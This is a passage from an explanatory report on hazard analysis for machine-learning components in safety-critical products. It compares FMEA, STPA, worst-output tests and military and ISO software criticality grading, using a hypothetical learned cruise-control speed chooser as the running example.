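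To decide whether a latent hazard matters, engineers need to connect it to what the vehicle does. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching or related guide words at different levels, but they admit that the choice of guide words is subjective and that experts may describe the same cause in different terms. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect the levels, with made-up numbers for illustration. One of their remedies for mislabelled images is to keep the model's reliability for critical objects above "X", but they don't give a value for X, which an engineer would need to judge whether the vehicle is safe enough.

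The analysis covers only perception, not the learned system that plans the vehicle's movements. Qi and colleagues suggest that engineers could apply HILLS to recordings of accidents, but they did not check their results against real incidents. Their study therefore doesn't show how many of the hazards that matter in practice HILLS would find.

### Was FMEA built for the wrong kind of failure?

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI at all. She argues that engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts have clear functions and fail randomly at measurable rates. Learned components fail systematically, and their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. She also argues that analysing parts misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Ranjith (2026) writes in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* that most companies still apply versions of FMEA designed for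 predictable hardware failures to medical devices that include AI.

The point about random failures is a strong argument against occurrence ratings, as the sign detector example suggests, but a weaker one against the rest of the table. Engineers can write "speed too high" and rate its severity without a failure rate, as they do in HARA. Process FMEA, on which Torc based its method, covers mistakes people make in carrying out a process, many of which are systematic.

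Engineers no longer use FMEA only for hardware. In January, the engineering society SAE (2026) published an FMEA standard that includes a version for software. Khlaaf had argued that "software FMEA" usually refers to low-level devices such as programmable controllers, which are not what AI developers mean by software. The SAE standard, however, applies to any software, though this alone doesn't show that FMEA works well for learned components.

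Khlaaf's point about the whole system is harder to answer. An engineer listing the ways Ford's cruise control could fail would have had no reason to include its rule of ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed, because Ford intended the rule. FMEA also traces the effects of one failure at a time, but each BlueCruise crash arose from several weaknesses at once.

A defender of FMEA can reply that it was only ever one part of a wider analysis. Khlaaf agrees, saying that FMEA is for finding defects in components and that engineers should use it within a framework that covers the behaviour of the system. Torc's engineers say much the same about their version. Both sides therefore accept that a good FMEA is not enough, and engineers still have to choose another method to find the hazards it misses. One candidate is STPA, which researchers have compared with FMEA in experiments.

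This reply is a reasonable defence of using FMEA to improve a component, but it doesn't support using FMEA alone to decide whether the component is safety-relevant, because that decision depends on hazards that engineers must find by other means.

### When is a harmless FMEA enough?

An empty FMEA shows only that the team thought of no failures. It is never a good reason to call a learned component irrelevant to safety, since any component that produces an output can produce a wrong one.

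A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that lists failures but finds them all harmless is better evidence, provided that it judges them harmless because of their effects. If a team dismisses a dangerous output because it seems rare or easy to detect, the conclusion depends on the ratings that are least reliable for learned components. But if even the worst output at the worst moment could not hurt anyone, the team doesn't need to know what would cause it or how often it would happen.

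An FMEA can justify leaving a learned component off the list of safety-relevant parts if the component controls only the colour of a car's cabin lights while the car is parked, because its worst output is an ugly colour. That conclusion would no longer hold if the component could also change the brightness while somebody is driving at night, because it could dazzle the driver.

The team has to trace the effects of each failure far enough. An analyst who stopped an FMEA of GM's ignition switch at "engine stalls" would have missed that the airbags were disabled too. The team also has to include outputs that are wrong for the situation even though nothing is broken. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that people wrongly take a QM grade to mean that a component is free of hazards from such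 outputs.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a learned component that helps decide whether a road is suitable for hands-free driving. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. They graded this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. When they assessed the same feature for functional insufficiencies, they found that the error could cause severe injuries that drivers could not always prevent. They assumed that the remaining risk was too high without measuring it, so the example shows how a QM component could be dangerous but doesn't establish the level of risk in this case.

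A finding that a component's failure is harmless can also go out of date. Failure of the tank gauge at Buncefield became more dangerous as supervisors came to depend on the gauge, and an FMEA done earlier might have rated that failure a nuisance. A team that relies on such a finding should therefore record which people and functions use the component's output, and repeat the analysis when that changes.

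The speed chooser fails this test because one of its possible outputs could kill somebody. A speed limiter alone would not change that, because it would not stop the car from travelling dangerously slowly.

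## Does analysing control and interaction find what part-by-part methods miss?

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that arise from how parts and people control one another, including accidents in which every part works. With it they find hazards that don't fit easily in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table. But comparisons of the two methods differ on how much STPA adds, and there is very little evidence on whether the extra hazards are the ones that later hurt people.

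The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 in Warsaw in September 1993 is a typical accident without a broken part. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320's software blocked it until the aircraft appeared to be on the ground. According to Thomas (2018), the software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid over the water on the runway. Reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later reduced the required load to two tons.

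An FMEA could have included "no reverse thrust after landing", but engineers would then have looked for a fault that could cause it, and there wasn't one.

### The four steps

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding words like "unsafe", because "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight" gives engineers nothing specific to prevent. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, for instance that aircraft must keep a minimum distance from other objects.

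In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a computer, a person or an organisation. It sends commands, called control actions, to whatever it controls and receives feedback in return. Every controller also has a process model, the information it uses to represent the thing it controls. A person's process model is what they believe about that thing. The drivers of Fiat Chrysler cars had a wrong process model when they got out, mistakenly thinking the car was in Park.

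Analysts then take each control action and ask when it could lead to a hazard. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways this can happen:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires.
- A controller gives an unsafe command.
- A controller gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Braking is usually safe, but braking hard with a lorry close behind may not be. Rismani and colleagues explain that a complete entry therefore names the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard.

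In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act this way or why a correct command might have no effect. Possible reasons include a broken sensor, missing feedback, a mistaken requirement and a process model that no longer matches the world.

### An STPA of the speed chooser

For the speed chooser, the loss is death or injury. One hazard is the car travelling too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead. Another is the car travelling much more slowly than the traffic behind it.

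These hazards describe the car and the road, so they don't depend on how the manufacturer has defined the speed chooser's function, whereas a HARA or HAZOP starts from that definition. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe.

The control structure has three controllers. Suppose that they work like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
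| Driver | Switches cruise control on or off, brakes, picks another speed | View of the road, speedometer |
| Speed chooser | Raises or lowers the set speed | The car's position, speeds the driver has chosen before |
| Cruise control | Applies power or brakes | Measured speed |

Two gaps are already visible at this stage of the analysis. The speed chooser gets no feedback about temporary speed limits or people working beside the road. The driver can see the new speed but not the reason for it.

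Here are four unsafe control actions for the command "raise the set speed":

| Way it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The speed chooser does not raise the set speed when the car joins a fast motorway | Too slow |
| Unsafe when given | The speed chooser raises the set speed while the car is passing through roadworks | Too fast |
| Too early | The speed chooser raises the set speed for the open road before the car has passed the last workers | Too fast |
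| Too long | The speed chooser keeps raising the set speed in steps after the traffic ahead has begun to slow | Too fast |

The speed chooser's original flaw, holding a high speed as the car enters roadworks, is not in this table. It involves another command, "lower the set speed", which the chooser does not give when safety requires it. Analysts have to go through every command to find this flaw.

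Suppose a long stretch of roadworks begins with a lane so narrow that even drivers who usually speed through roadworks slow down. After a kilometre the lane widens and they speed up again, although people are still working beside it. The speed chooser has learned to do the same. A driver feels the car slow down and concludes it has detected the roadworks. When the car accelerates, she assumes the roadworks are over. She is watching the road, but she hesitates when a worker steps out, and the car hits him.

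Nothing in this scenario is broken. The speed chooser matched drivers' habits, the cruise control held the chosen speed, the brakes worked, and the driver drew a reasonable conclusion from what she had felt. The manufacturer could give the speed chooser the temporary speed limits, or require the driver to confirm every increase. Requiring confirmation adds a control action that analysts would also have to examine, because a driver who confirms increases every day may stop thinking about them.

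A correct command can also lose its effect. If the driver brakes at the roadworks, the cruise control switches off, as it should. If she then presses "resume" to hold her current speed, the cruise control may return to the higher speed that the speed chooser last set.

STPA is much less helpful for finding out what the model has learned. For example, engineers could not tell from the diagram that the speed chooser also accelerates near a certain kind of road sign. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is hard to apply to the model alone, because developers don't control what the model learns. STPA is therefore better suited to failures that emerge from interactions between parts and people than to failures inside a learned function.

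BlueCruise's failures mostly arose from how parts and people interacted. In an STPA, unlike an FMEA, engineers would have a reason to list "the cruise control does not brake when a stationary vehicle is ahead", because it is an unsafe control action whether Ford intended it or not. They would then ask who else could brake, which would lead them to consider the driver's overreliance on the system. This is easy to see after the crashes and doesn't prove that a team would have written it down beforehand.

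### Do analysts find more hazards with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in all the comparisons with older methods, analysts using STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. For details, their handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Other researchers have reported more mixed results.

The comparison least favourable to STPA is *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), in which Sulaman, Beer and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results. They used both on a system that warns a driver of a possible collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The system included a radar, a camera, and separate controllers for collisions, brakes and engine torque.

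One possible explanation is that their FMEA was unusually broad. It covered software as well as hardware, and they looked for causes such as errors in the connections between components, missed deadlines and security breaches. An analyst who asks about all of these is already looking at interactions. Sulaman had also led the earlier study that produced the STPA, so the researchers may have brought some of its findings to the FMEA. They compared the two methods qualitatively on a single system, so their results can't show which method would usually find more.

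Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but STPA took these beginners longer. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, this time over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function could go wrong. Both comparisons concern the requirements that analysts produce, and having more requirements doesn't necessarily make a product safer.

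A study of a medical robot suggests that the methods can complement each other. MammoBot is a two-armed prototype that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) divided the procedure into eight stages, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. They first applied a variant of HAZOP with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value", then used STPA to examine what the radiographer and the patient might do.

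The researchers produced 27 new or revised requirements. They attribute 13 to the HAZOP variant alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. They limited STPA to human actions and chose not to repeat the technical faults they had already found, so these figures do not show that the HAZOP variant is better.

The requirements that came only from STPA mostly concern what people know and feel. For example, the radiographer must check on the patient's wellbeing before each exposure, and the robot must indicate why it is waiting. Everyone must also be able to see whether the radiographer or the robot decides when to move to the next stage. These requirements would be difficult to find by asking how a robot arm can fail.

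But the HAZOP variant also exposed many timing problems between people and the robot, such as the arms moving before the patient was ready. The researchers had applied its guide words to the whole procedure instead of a list of parts. Some of STPA's advantage may therefore come from a diagram that includes people, which engineers could also use with an older method.

### What STPA found in systems that learn

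Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning. One predicts sepsis in premature babies, one learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and one generates images for video storyboards. They drew three diagrams for each system, covering different parts of its development and use.

They found three main kinds of unsafe control action. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a filter that blocks harmful images. The third kind came from poor communication, which might leave a team developing a model with the wrong safety requirements or no time to meet them before the launch. In all three cases, teams also lacked information from each other, often because one group had collected the data and another built the model later.

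An analyst who examined only the finished model would overlook the missing communication, though an engineer using Torc's version of FMEA might find it in the training process. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings with experts and against published research, but did not compare them with another method's results or with later incidents. The study therefore shows that engineers can use STPA on learned components, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

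The most relevant finding for the speed chooser comes from Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*. They examined the risk scores that many US states use to identify patients who may misuse prescription drugs. The states want to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the scores are aimed at reducing drug diversion, which includes the illegal sale of prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues concluded that reducing diversion might even increase deaths, if patients who are refused a prescription turn to more dangerous illegal drugs.

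A model could predict diversion perfectly and still contribute to this harm, just as the speed chooser can copy drivers perfectly and still kill a worker. Jatho and colleagues note that overdose deaths rose as diversion and opioid prescribing fell. Many other things affected the opioid epidemic at the same time, so this does not show that the scores caused the deaths.

The analysts had no access to the scoring system or its data, and worked from operating manuals, legal documents and research on similar models. Not needing access is an important practical advantage over methods that require engineers to understand a model's internal parts. But they could only study the system described in those documents, which may differ from the one in use.

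### Does a longer list include the accidents that happen?

When researchers compare STPA with other methods, they usually compare the lists of hazards without waiting to see which accidents happen. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 400, and five kinds of accident happen after the product goes on sale. If the first team had listed four of the five and the second only three, most of these comparisons would still favour the second team.

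Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons, an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is much stronger evidence than a count of hazards. However, they do not say in the handbook how many comparisons had this result, or how often analysts using STPA missed the cause.

A trial at Google, described in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), provides some evidence too. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to Google's account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done before them. The trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, not injuries, and Thomas co-wrote the account. A defect is also easier to recognise as important once it has caused an incident.

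Hong and colleagues argue that developers could have anticipated many "unintended consequences". Their argument is persuasive for accidents such as those involving GM's ignition switch and Fiat Chrysler's gear lever.

But listing a hazard is only part of anticipating it. Hong and colleagues chose three of the hazards they had found in their trail-recommending app to design safeguards for: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring system, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not choose the hazard of trails in dangerous conditions, although it was probably the most likely to kill somebody. They were demonstrating a method and had no duty to fix the app, but a manufacturer could make the same choice and later have an accident caused by a hazard it had already listed.

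Their example also shows how the later steps can improve a safeguard. They had proposed a dashboard for monitoring the app. When they examined the operator's actions, they realised that nothing ensured the operator would look at it, or keep looking after too many false alerts. So they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a monthly check with the operator.

Mylius suggests that STPA could help developers of the most advanced AI systems find causes of harm that less structured discussions miss, though he accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. Neither his analysis nor the other studies of AI compared predicted hazards with what happened later. Researchers could make this comparison by giving several teams the design documents of a product whose accidents the teams don't know about, and having each team use a different method. Until somebody does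 this for learned components, the main argument for STPA is that it has analysts look for known causes of accidents that other methods tend to leave out.

### What can analysts still miss?

An STPA depends on the accuracy of its diagram. A team that drew GM's ignition switch without a line from the key's position to the airbags would have repeated the engineers' mistake. STPA would have prompted the team to ask what else used the key's position, but somebody would still have had to know that the airbags did.

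Leveson and Thomas explain that a control structure diagram shows commands and information but usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread between them. An engineer worried about a hot battery next to a fuel line therefore needs another method.

The results of an STPA also depend on who does it. Jatho and colleagues believe that analysts' expertise limits an STPA much more than it limits a conventional safety analysis. Their team for the drug scores had five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, and they found the sociologist's contribution especially valuable. Rismani and colleagues add that analysts' values affect the result, because analysts decide which losses count and how to simplify the system.

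No step in STPA proves that the list is complete. Rismani and colleagues say that their scenarios are not exhaustive. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This should make it easier to notice when a team has skipped a question about a controller in the diagram, but it can't reveal a controller that was left out.

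STPA also gives little help with deciding what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can rank results by the losses they lead to, such as a death or a delay. But every unsafe control action for the speed chooser could lead to a death, so they would all rank at the top. STPA has no equivalent of HARA's exposure and controllability ratings. VTT, a Finnish research centre, covers prioritising results in its guide to STPA, but as an extension to the method's four steps.

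The lack of probabilities is an advantage when analysing learned components, whose failure rates are often guesses, because an analyst can't dismiss a deadly scenario by assigning it a low probability. But the manufacturer has a limited budget and will still have to rank the scenarios somehow.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA needs far fewer resources than older methods, while Hong and colleagues call it labour-intensive and say that their own analysis quickly became hard to manage. This is partly because Hong and colleagues considered every kind of loss, including the loss of personalisation, and ended up with far more hazards than the handbook recommends. A carmaker could keep the analysis smaller by starting with deaths and injuries alone.

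Language models can reduce the work. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to analyse all the losses on their list in a few minutes for less than two dollars. But people still need as much time to read a long list and decide what matters, and this becomes the largest part of the work.

### Is it wrong to ask about one component?

Some safety researchers believe engineers should not ask whether a single component is safety-relevant. Jatho and colleagues, following Leveson, argue that safety is a property of systems, not of components.

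The Warsaw crash supports analysing control and interaction, because the landing software blocked reverse thrust as designed, and making it more reliable would not have changed that. The sepsis warning that Rismani and colleagues studied also supports it. Doctors who are free to ignore the warning can weigh it against everything else they know, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model partly controls them. The same model could then cause far more harm, and no test of the model alone would show the difference.

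Labelling a component safety-relevant can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problem. If a manufacturer gives the speed chooser this label, its engineers may spend a year making it better at predicting drivers' preferred speeds. It could still choose dangerous speeds just as often, or even more often.

However, somebody still has to decide whether each component is safety-relevant. A manufacturer must decide which team gets safety engineers and which code needs independent testing. It can't work out where to spend its money knowing only that safety belongs to the whole system. Standards and laws also require decisions about individual components.

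Analysts using STPA eventually face the same task. They start with the whole system but finish with requirements, each of which somebody has to build into a particular component or procedure. Jatho and colleagues object to relying on component tests alone, but they do not dismiss them. They also stress that decisions about data and models can affect the safety of the whole system.

The two positions are compatible if engineers analyse the system before labelling its components. They could then call a component safety-relevant if it plays a part in any unsafe control action or loss scenario that ends in injury. The speed chooser would qualify, even though its purpose is comfort and it can contribute to an injury without a fault. The display that shows the chosen speed without the reason for it would also qualify, though few engineers would have suspected it.

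This rule would label many components as safety-relevant, because a thorough team can find some role in an accident for almost anything a driver sees or touches. Each label would also depend on the system in the diagram. If the manufacturer later put the same speed chooser in a car that steers itself, the driver would have less reason to watch the road, and the engineers would have to repeat the analysis.

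## Can a component be graded by what it is able to affect?

Engineers can also decide whether a component is safety-relevant without listing its failures. They assume it may produce any output it can, at the worst possible moment, and ask whether anybody could get hurt. If nobody could, they can classify the component as not safety-relevant.

Grading a component by what it can affect can save a lot of work. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) lists 31 root causes of failure in systems that use machine learning, such as mislabelled data and hacking. Checking each cause against at least 15 weapon functions would give the US Navy's safety reviewers at least 465 combinations to assess. An engineer who starts from the outputs can ignore many of the differences between causes, because a speed that is too high is just as dangerous whether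 it comes from mislabelled data or a hacker.

### The worst-output test

To apply this test, engineers list everything the component can send to the rest of the product, including late outputs, rapid changes and no output. For each one, they look for the situation in which it would do the most damage and trace what would happen. They can count on another part to prevent the harm only if that part would still work while the component was failing.

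The test requires no knowledge of how the component fails. Nobody can fully describe the function a component has learned, but its connections to the rest of the product determine which outputs it can send. If none of those outputs can lead to harm in any situation, the component's outputs are harmless whatever function it has learned. For a component that acts repeatedly, the same must be true of every sequence of outputs it can send. A car that switches between 90 and 110 km/h every few seconds endangers the driver behind, even if both speeds suit the road.

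An engineer could have applied this test to Nest's wave-to-silence alarm without studying how it recognised a wave, because the worst the feature could do was silence the alarm during a fire.

The conclusion also holds after retraining. The 2023 draft of ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, published in 2024) warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Its test results then become less useful, but the set of outputs it can send stays the same.

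A rare situation counts as much as a common one, unlike in a HARA. This suits learned components because they tend to make more mistakes in unusual situations.

### When an accurate output is dangerous

Engineers applying the test need to know which outputs are dangerous, and a dangerous output is not always wrong. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component's outputs can put the whole system in a hazardous state. The classification depends on whether the output was accurate and whether developers expected it, based on what they saw when validating the model. An output is accurate if it is close to the correct answer, or to the best action according to the goal set in training.

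This gives four "hazard contribution modes", which they illustrate with cars and a drone:

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car measures its distance from the lane markings correctly, but they are old markings that no longer apply, and it drifts into the next lane | Sensor errors make the markings seem further away than they are, and the car steers out of its lane |
| Unexpected | A drone avoids a collision by banking left, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A car does not detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

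An engineer looking for errors would miss both examples in the "Accurate" column. Smith and colleagues avoid this by judging each output against separate standards for accuracy, meeting the requirements, and safety.

The speed chooser shows why the standards have to be separate. Suppose a driver would choose 100 km/h while passing workers, where the highest safe speed is 60 km/h. The developers call any output within 3 km/h of the driver's choice accurate, and the requirements allow a difference of 10 km/h. An output of 100 km/h would meet both standards and still be unsafe.

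| Speed chosen | Compared with the driver's preference | Compared with the safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 101 km/h | Accurate | Unsafe |
| 108 km/h | Inaccurate, but meets the requirement | Unsafe |
| 58 km/h | Fails the requirement | Safe |

The only safe output fails the requirement. When the speed chooser speeds through roadworks, it is an example of the expected and accurate mode, because it is doing what its developers trained it to do.

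For expected failure modes, Smith and colleagues mainly recommend prevention, for instance by including the dangerous conditions in the training data or penalising unsafe outputs during training. Unexpected failure modes need more protection while the product is running, such as a monitor that compares outputs with a safety limit, a way to disconnect the component, or a second component built differently.

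To argue that accurate outputs are safe, developers have to show that each one is harmless or that something blocks it when it crosses the safety limit. Smith and colleagues point out that blocking an output depends on the product detecting that it has crossed the limit. For the speed chooser, the product has to detect workers beside the road.

They leave open how to set the safety limit. The limit could be a single number for a component that outputs a speed, but it would be much more complicated for one that recognises objects. They also leave out interactions between components, though they acknowledge that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on those interactions. They propose using the modes alongside FMEA.

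### Grading software by its authority

The worst-output test gives a yes or no, but manufacturers also need to know how much work to put into a component. The US military bases this partly on how much control the software has. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, explains that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. Engineers therefore combine the severity of the possible accident with one of five control categories.

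This table gives the resulting grade, called the software criticality index, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident, such as one that kills somebody:

| Control category | What the software can do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no reliable way for anyone or anything to step in | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 |
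| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent protections against each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and gives no safety-significant information | 5 |

At grade 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They can skip the code analysis at grade 2, and also the design analysis at grade 3. Grade 4, which applies to less severe accidents, requires only safety-specific tests. Grade 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the grade applies.

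Software in the first four categories needs some safety testing, even if the worst accident would be negligible. So the control category alone determines whether software counts as safety-relevant, and severity affects how much safety work it needs.

Under the military scheme, the speed chooser would be in category 2 if engineers accepted the driver as an independent safety mechanism and in category 1 if they didn't. It would get grade 1 either way, because a wrong speed can kill. The grade is therefore much less sensitive to optimism about drivers than it is under ISO 26262, where assumptions about the same driver could change it from QM to ASIL D.

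However, grade 1 requires code-level analysis. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) write in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that developers probably could not complete this analysis for a learned component. Unless somebody invents a new form of analysis, they think the best option is to reduce the severity of the possible accident or how much control the software has.

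Their example is a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and use a learned model to recognise the recipient. Giving a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic. In Nagy and Miller's analysis of the same scenario, an operator can check the recipient visually, cancel the delivery or take manual control. They argue that involving a person lowers the learned function's rating and makes the code check unnecessary.

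This works if the operator can stop a bad delivery. But Nagy and Miller also list operators' excessive trust in the system as a way it can fail. A manufacturer could add a "confirm" button, get a lower grade and skip the code analysis, even if operators press the button without looking.

The Air Force limits how low engineers at one of its test centres can rate the probability of an accident when they rely on a person to reduce a serious risk. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 0.001 and 0.1.

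These figures are rough, but they matter for a feature people use every day. Suppose the speed chooser asks a commuter to confirm a speed twice a day on 220 working days a year. She would wrongly confirm about one speed every two years at an error rate of 0.001, and 44 a year at 0.1.

The military scheme is still in use. The department reissued the standard with changes in September 2023, and this version covers hazards from autonomy and AI (AcqNotes, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*). DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would write a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the department approved one. The test centre's rules, issued in May 2026, still refer to the 2023 version.

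### Usage levels for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also grades AI by its role, assigning a "usage level" based on the AI's final impact on the system. It also assigns a class based on how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to the technology. Together, the level and class give a rough ranking of the risk.

The usage levels run from A to D. Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system, and level B is for AI that engineers use only to develop such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety functions but can affect them indirectly, for instance by making them act more often. At level D, the AI can't affect the safety functions at all because engineers have separated it from them and limited its behaviour.

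The speed chooser would be at level C. It isn't part of the emergency braking, but a higher speed makes the braking harder and leaves less time for it. The manufacturer could move it to level D only by changing the design, because better training data would not change its role. Engineers using these levels also have to consider which safety functions the car needs, not only which ones it has. Otherwise, if a car had no protection against excessive speed, the speed chooser would seem to have no safety function to affect.

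ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440, registered as a project in May 2024. The main change is that TR 5469 only offers information, whereas *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* sets requirements. Two further parts provide guidance and examples. According to BSI, the scope is still AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions.

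### Designing a component that can do less

If a component fails the worst-output test, engineers can change what it is able to do, most simply by putting a hard limit on its output. Suppose the brake on the rotating-blade machine can stop the blade in time at up to 3,000 revolutions per minute. A mechanical governor that enforces this maximum removes the danger of overspeeding, whatever the speed-setting feature has learned. Engineers also know how to analyse and test a governor.

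A limit must be enforced outside the learned component, because a component that is only trained to stay below 3,000 can still output a higher speed.

Engineers can also separate the component from the safety functions. Otherwise, a learned component that shares a computer with the braking software might use up the processing time the braking software needs or overwrite its memory. In ISO 26262, "freedom from interference" means that a failure in one part can't spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. If engineers can't show this for two pieces of software with different grades, they have to develop both to the higher grade.

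Separation is essential if a manufacturer wants to leave a component ungraded, but it solves only part of the problem. Memory protection would stop the speed chooser from corrupting the braking software, but not from sending the cruise control a valid request for 110 km/h in roadworks.

A third option is independent protection, where the component can still produce a dangerous output but a separate safeguard prevents the harm. For example, emergency braking might intervene when a car approaches a stopped vehicle too fast. This is weaker than a hard limit because the safeguard has to detect the danger and act in time.

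The Department of Defense ranks remedies in a similar order. It tells engineers to try first to eliminate the hazard, then to reduce the risk by changing the design, then to add protective devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

### The speed chooser with a limit

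Suppose the manufacturer adds conventional software that rejects any speed above the posted limit, including temporary limits at roadworks. If the software always has the correct limit, the speed chooser can no longer take the car through roadworks at motorway speed. The check is a major improvement, and it works even if the speed chooser still selects the higher speed.

But the posted limit is not always a safe speed. Suppose the limit is 110 km/h and fog has reduced visibility to 60 metres. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, a car travelling at the limit needs about 113 metres to stop. To stop within 60 metres, it could travel at no more than about 73 km/h, but the speed chooser could legally choose 110 km/h.

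The limit also doesn't prevent the car from driving too slowly. A minimum speed would not be a good solution, because the car sometimes has to crawl through a traffic jam.

The limit also doesn't make drivers more attentive. It may make them less attentive, because a car that always obeys the signs seems more trustworthy. A driver who has stopped checking the speed might not notice that the car is going too fast for the fog.

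The manufacturer could restrict the speed chooser further by letting it change the driver's chosen speed by no more than 5 km/h. If the driver has slowed to 70 km/h in the fog, the speed chooser can raise that to 75 at most. The feature would be much safer but also much less useful, since the driver would again be choosing the speed.

### Where the test goes wrong

Even a change of 5 km/h fails the test if engineers apply it strictly. In the same fog, the car can stop in about 56 metres from 70 km/h but needs about 62 metres from 75 km/h, so it would hit somebody standing 60 metres away only at the higher speed. An engineer could make a similar argument about a radio that suddenly gets louder and startles the driver. As with STPA, engineers could end up labelling as safety-relevant almost everything the driver notices.

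Engineers could ignore very small effects, but then they would have to judge what is small enough to ignore. The military grades help by requiring less work for software with less influence, but software that only informs a decision still needs analysis and in-depth testing if the accident could be catastrophic.

Passing the test is therefore much more informative than failing it. If a component passes, engineers have good reason to leave it off the list, provided they have traced its effects properly. If it fails, they know only that it could somehow contribute to harm, which may be true of half the components in the car.

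More seriously, a component can pass when it shouldn't. The tank gauge at Buncefield could not control the valves and only displayed a number on a screen. An engineer who traced only commands would have called it harmless. The military scheme is better because category 2 includes displays that an operator must act on immediately. But to put the gauge in that category, engineers would still have had to know that the supervisors had come to rely on it.

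A driver's reliance on the speed chooser can be dangerous even if every speed it chooses is sensible. After months of sensible speeds, the driver may stop watching for roadworks. She might then switch to an older car with ordinary cruise control and fail to slow down for them. The older car has no speed chooser, so this problem would not appear in any list of the speed chooser's outputs.

Engineers can also miss a connection through a shared sensor. The software that limits the speed chooser may get the temporary limit from a camera that reads road signs. If the emergency braking uses the same camera, dirt on the lens could hide both the sign and the stopped car behind it. A diagram of commands would not show the shared camera, so the speed limit and the braking would look independent.

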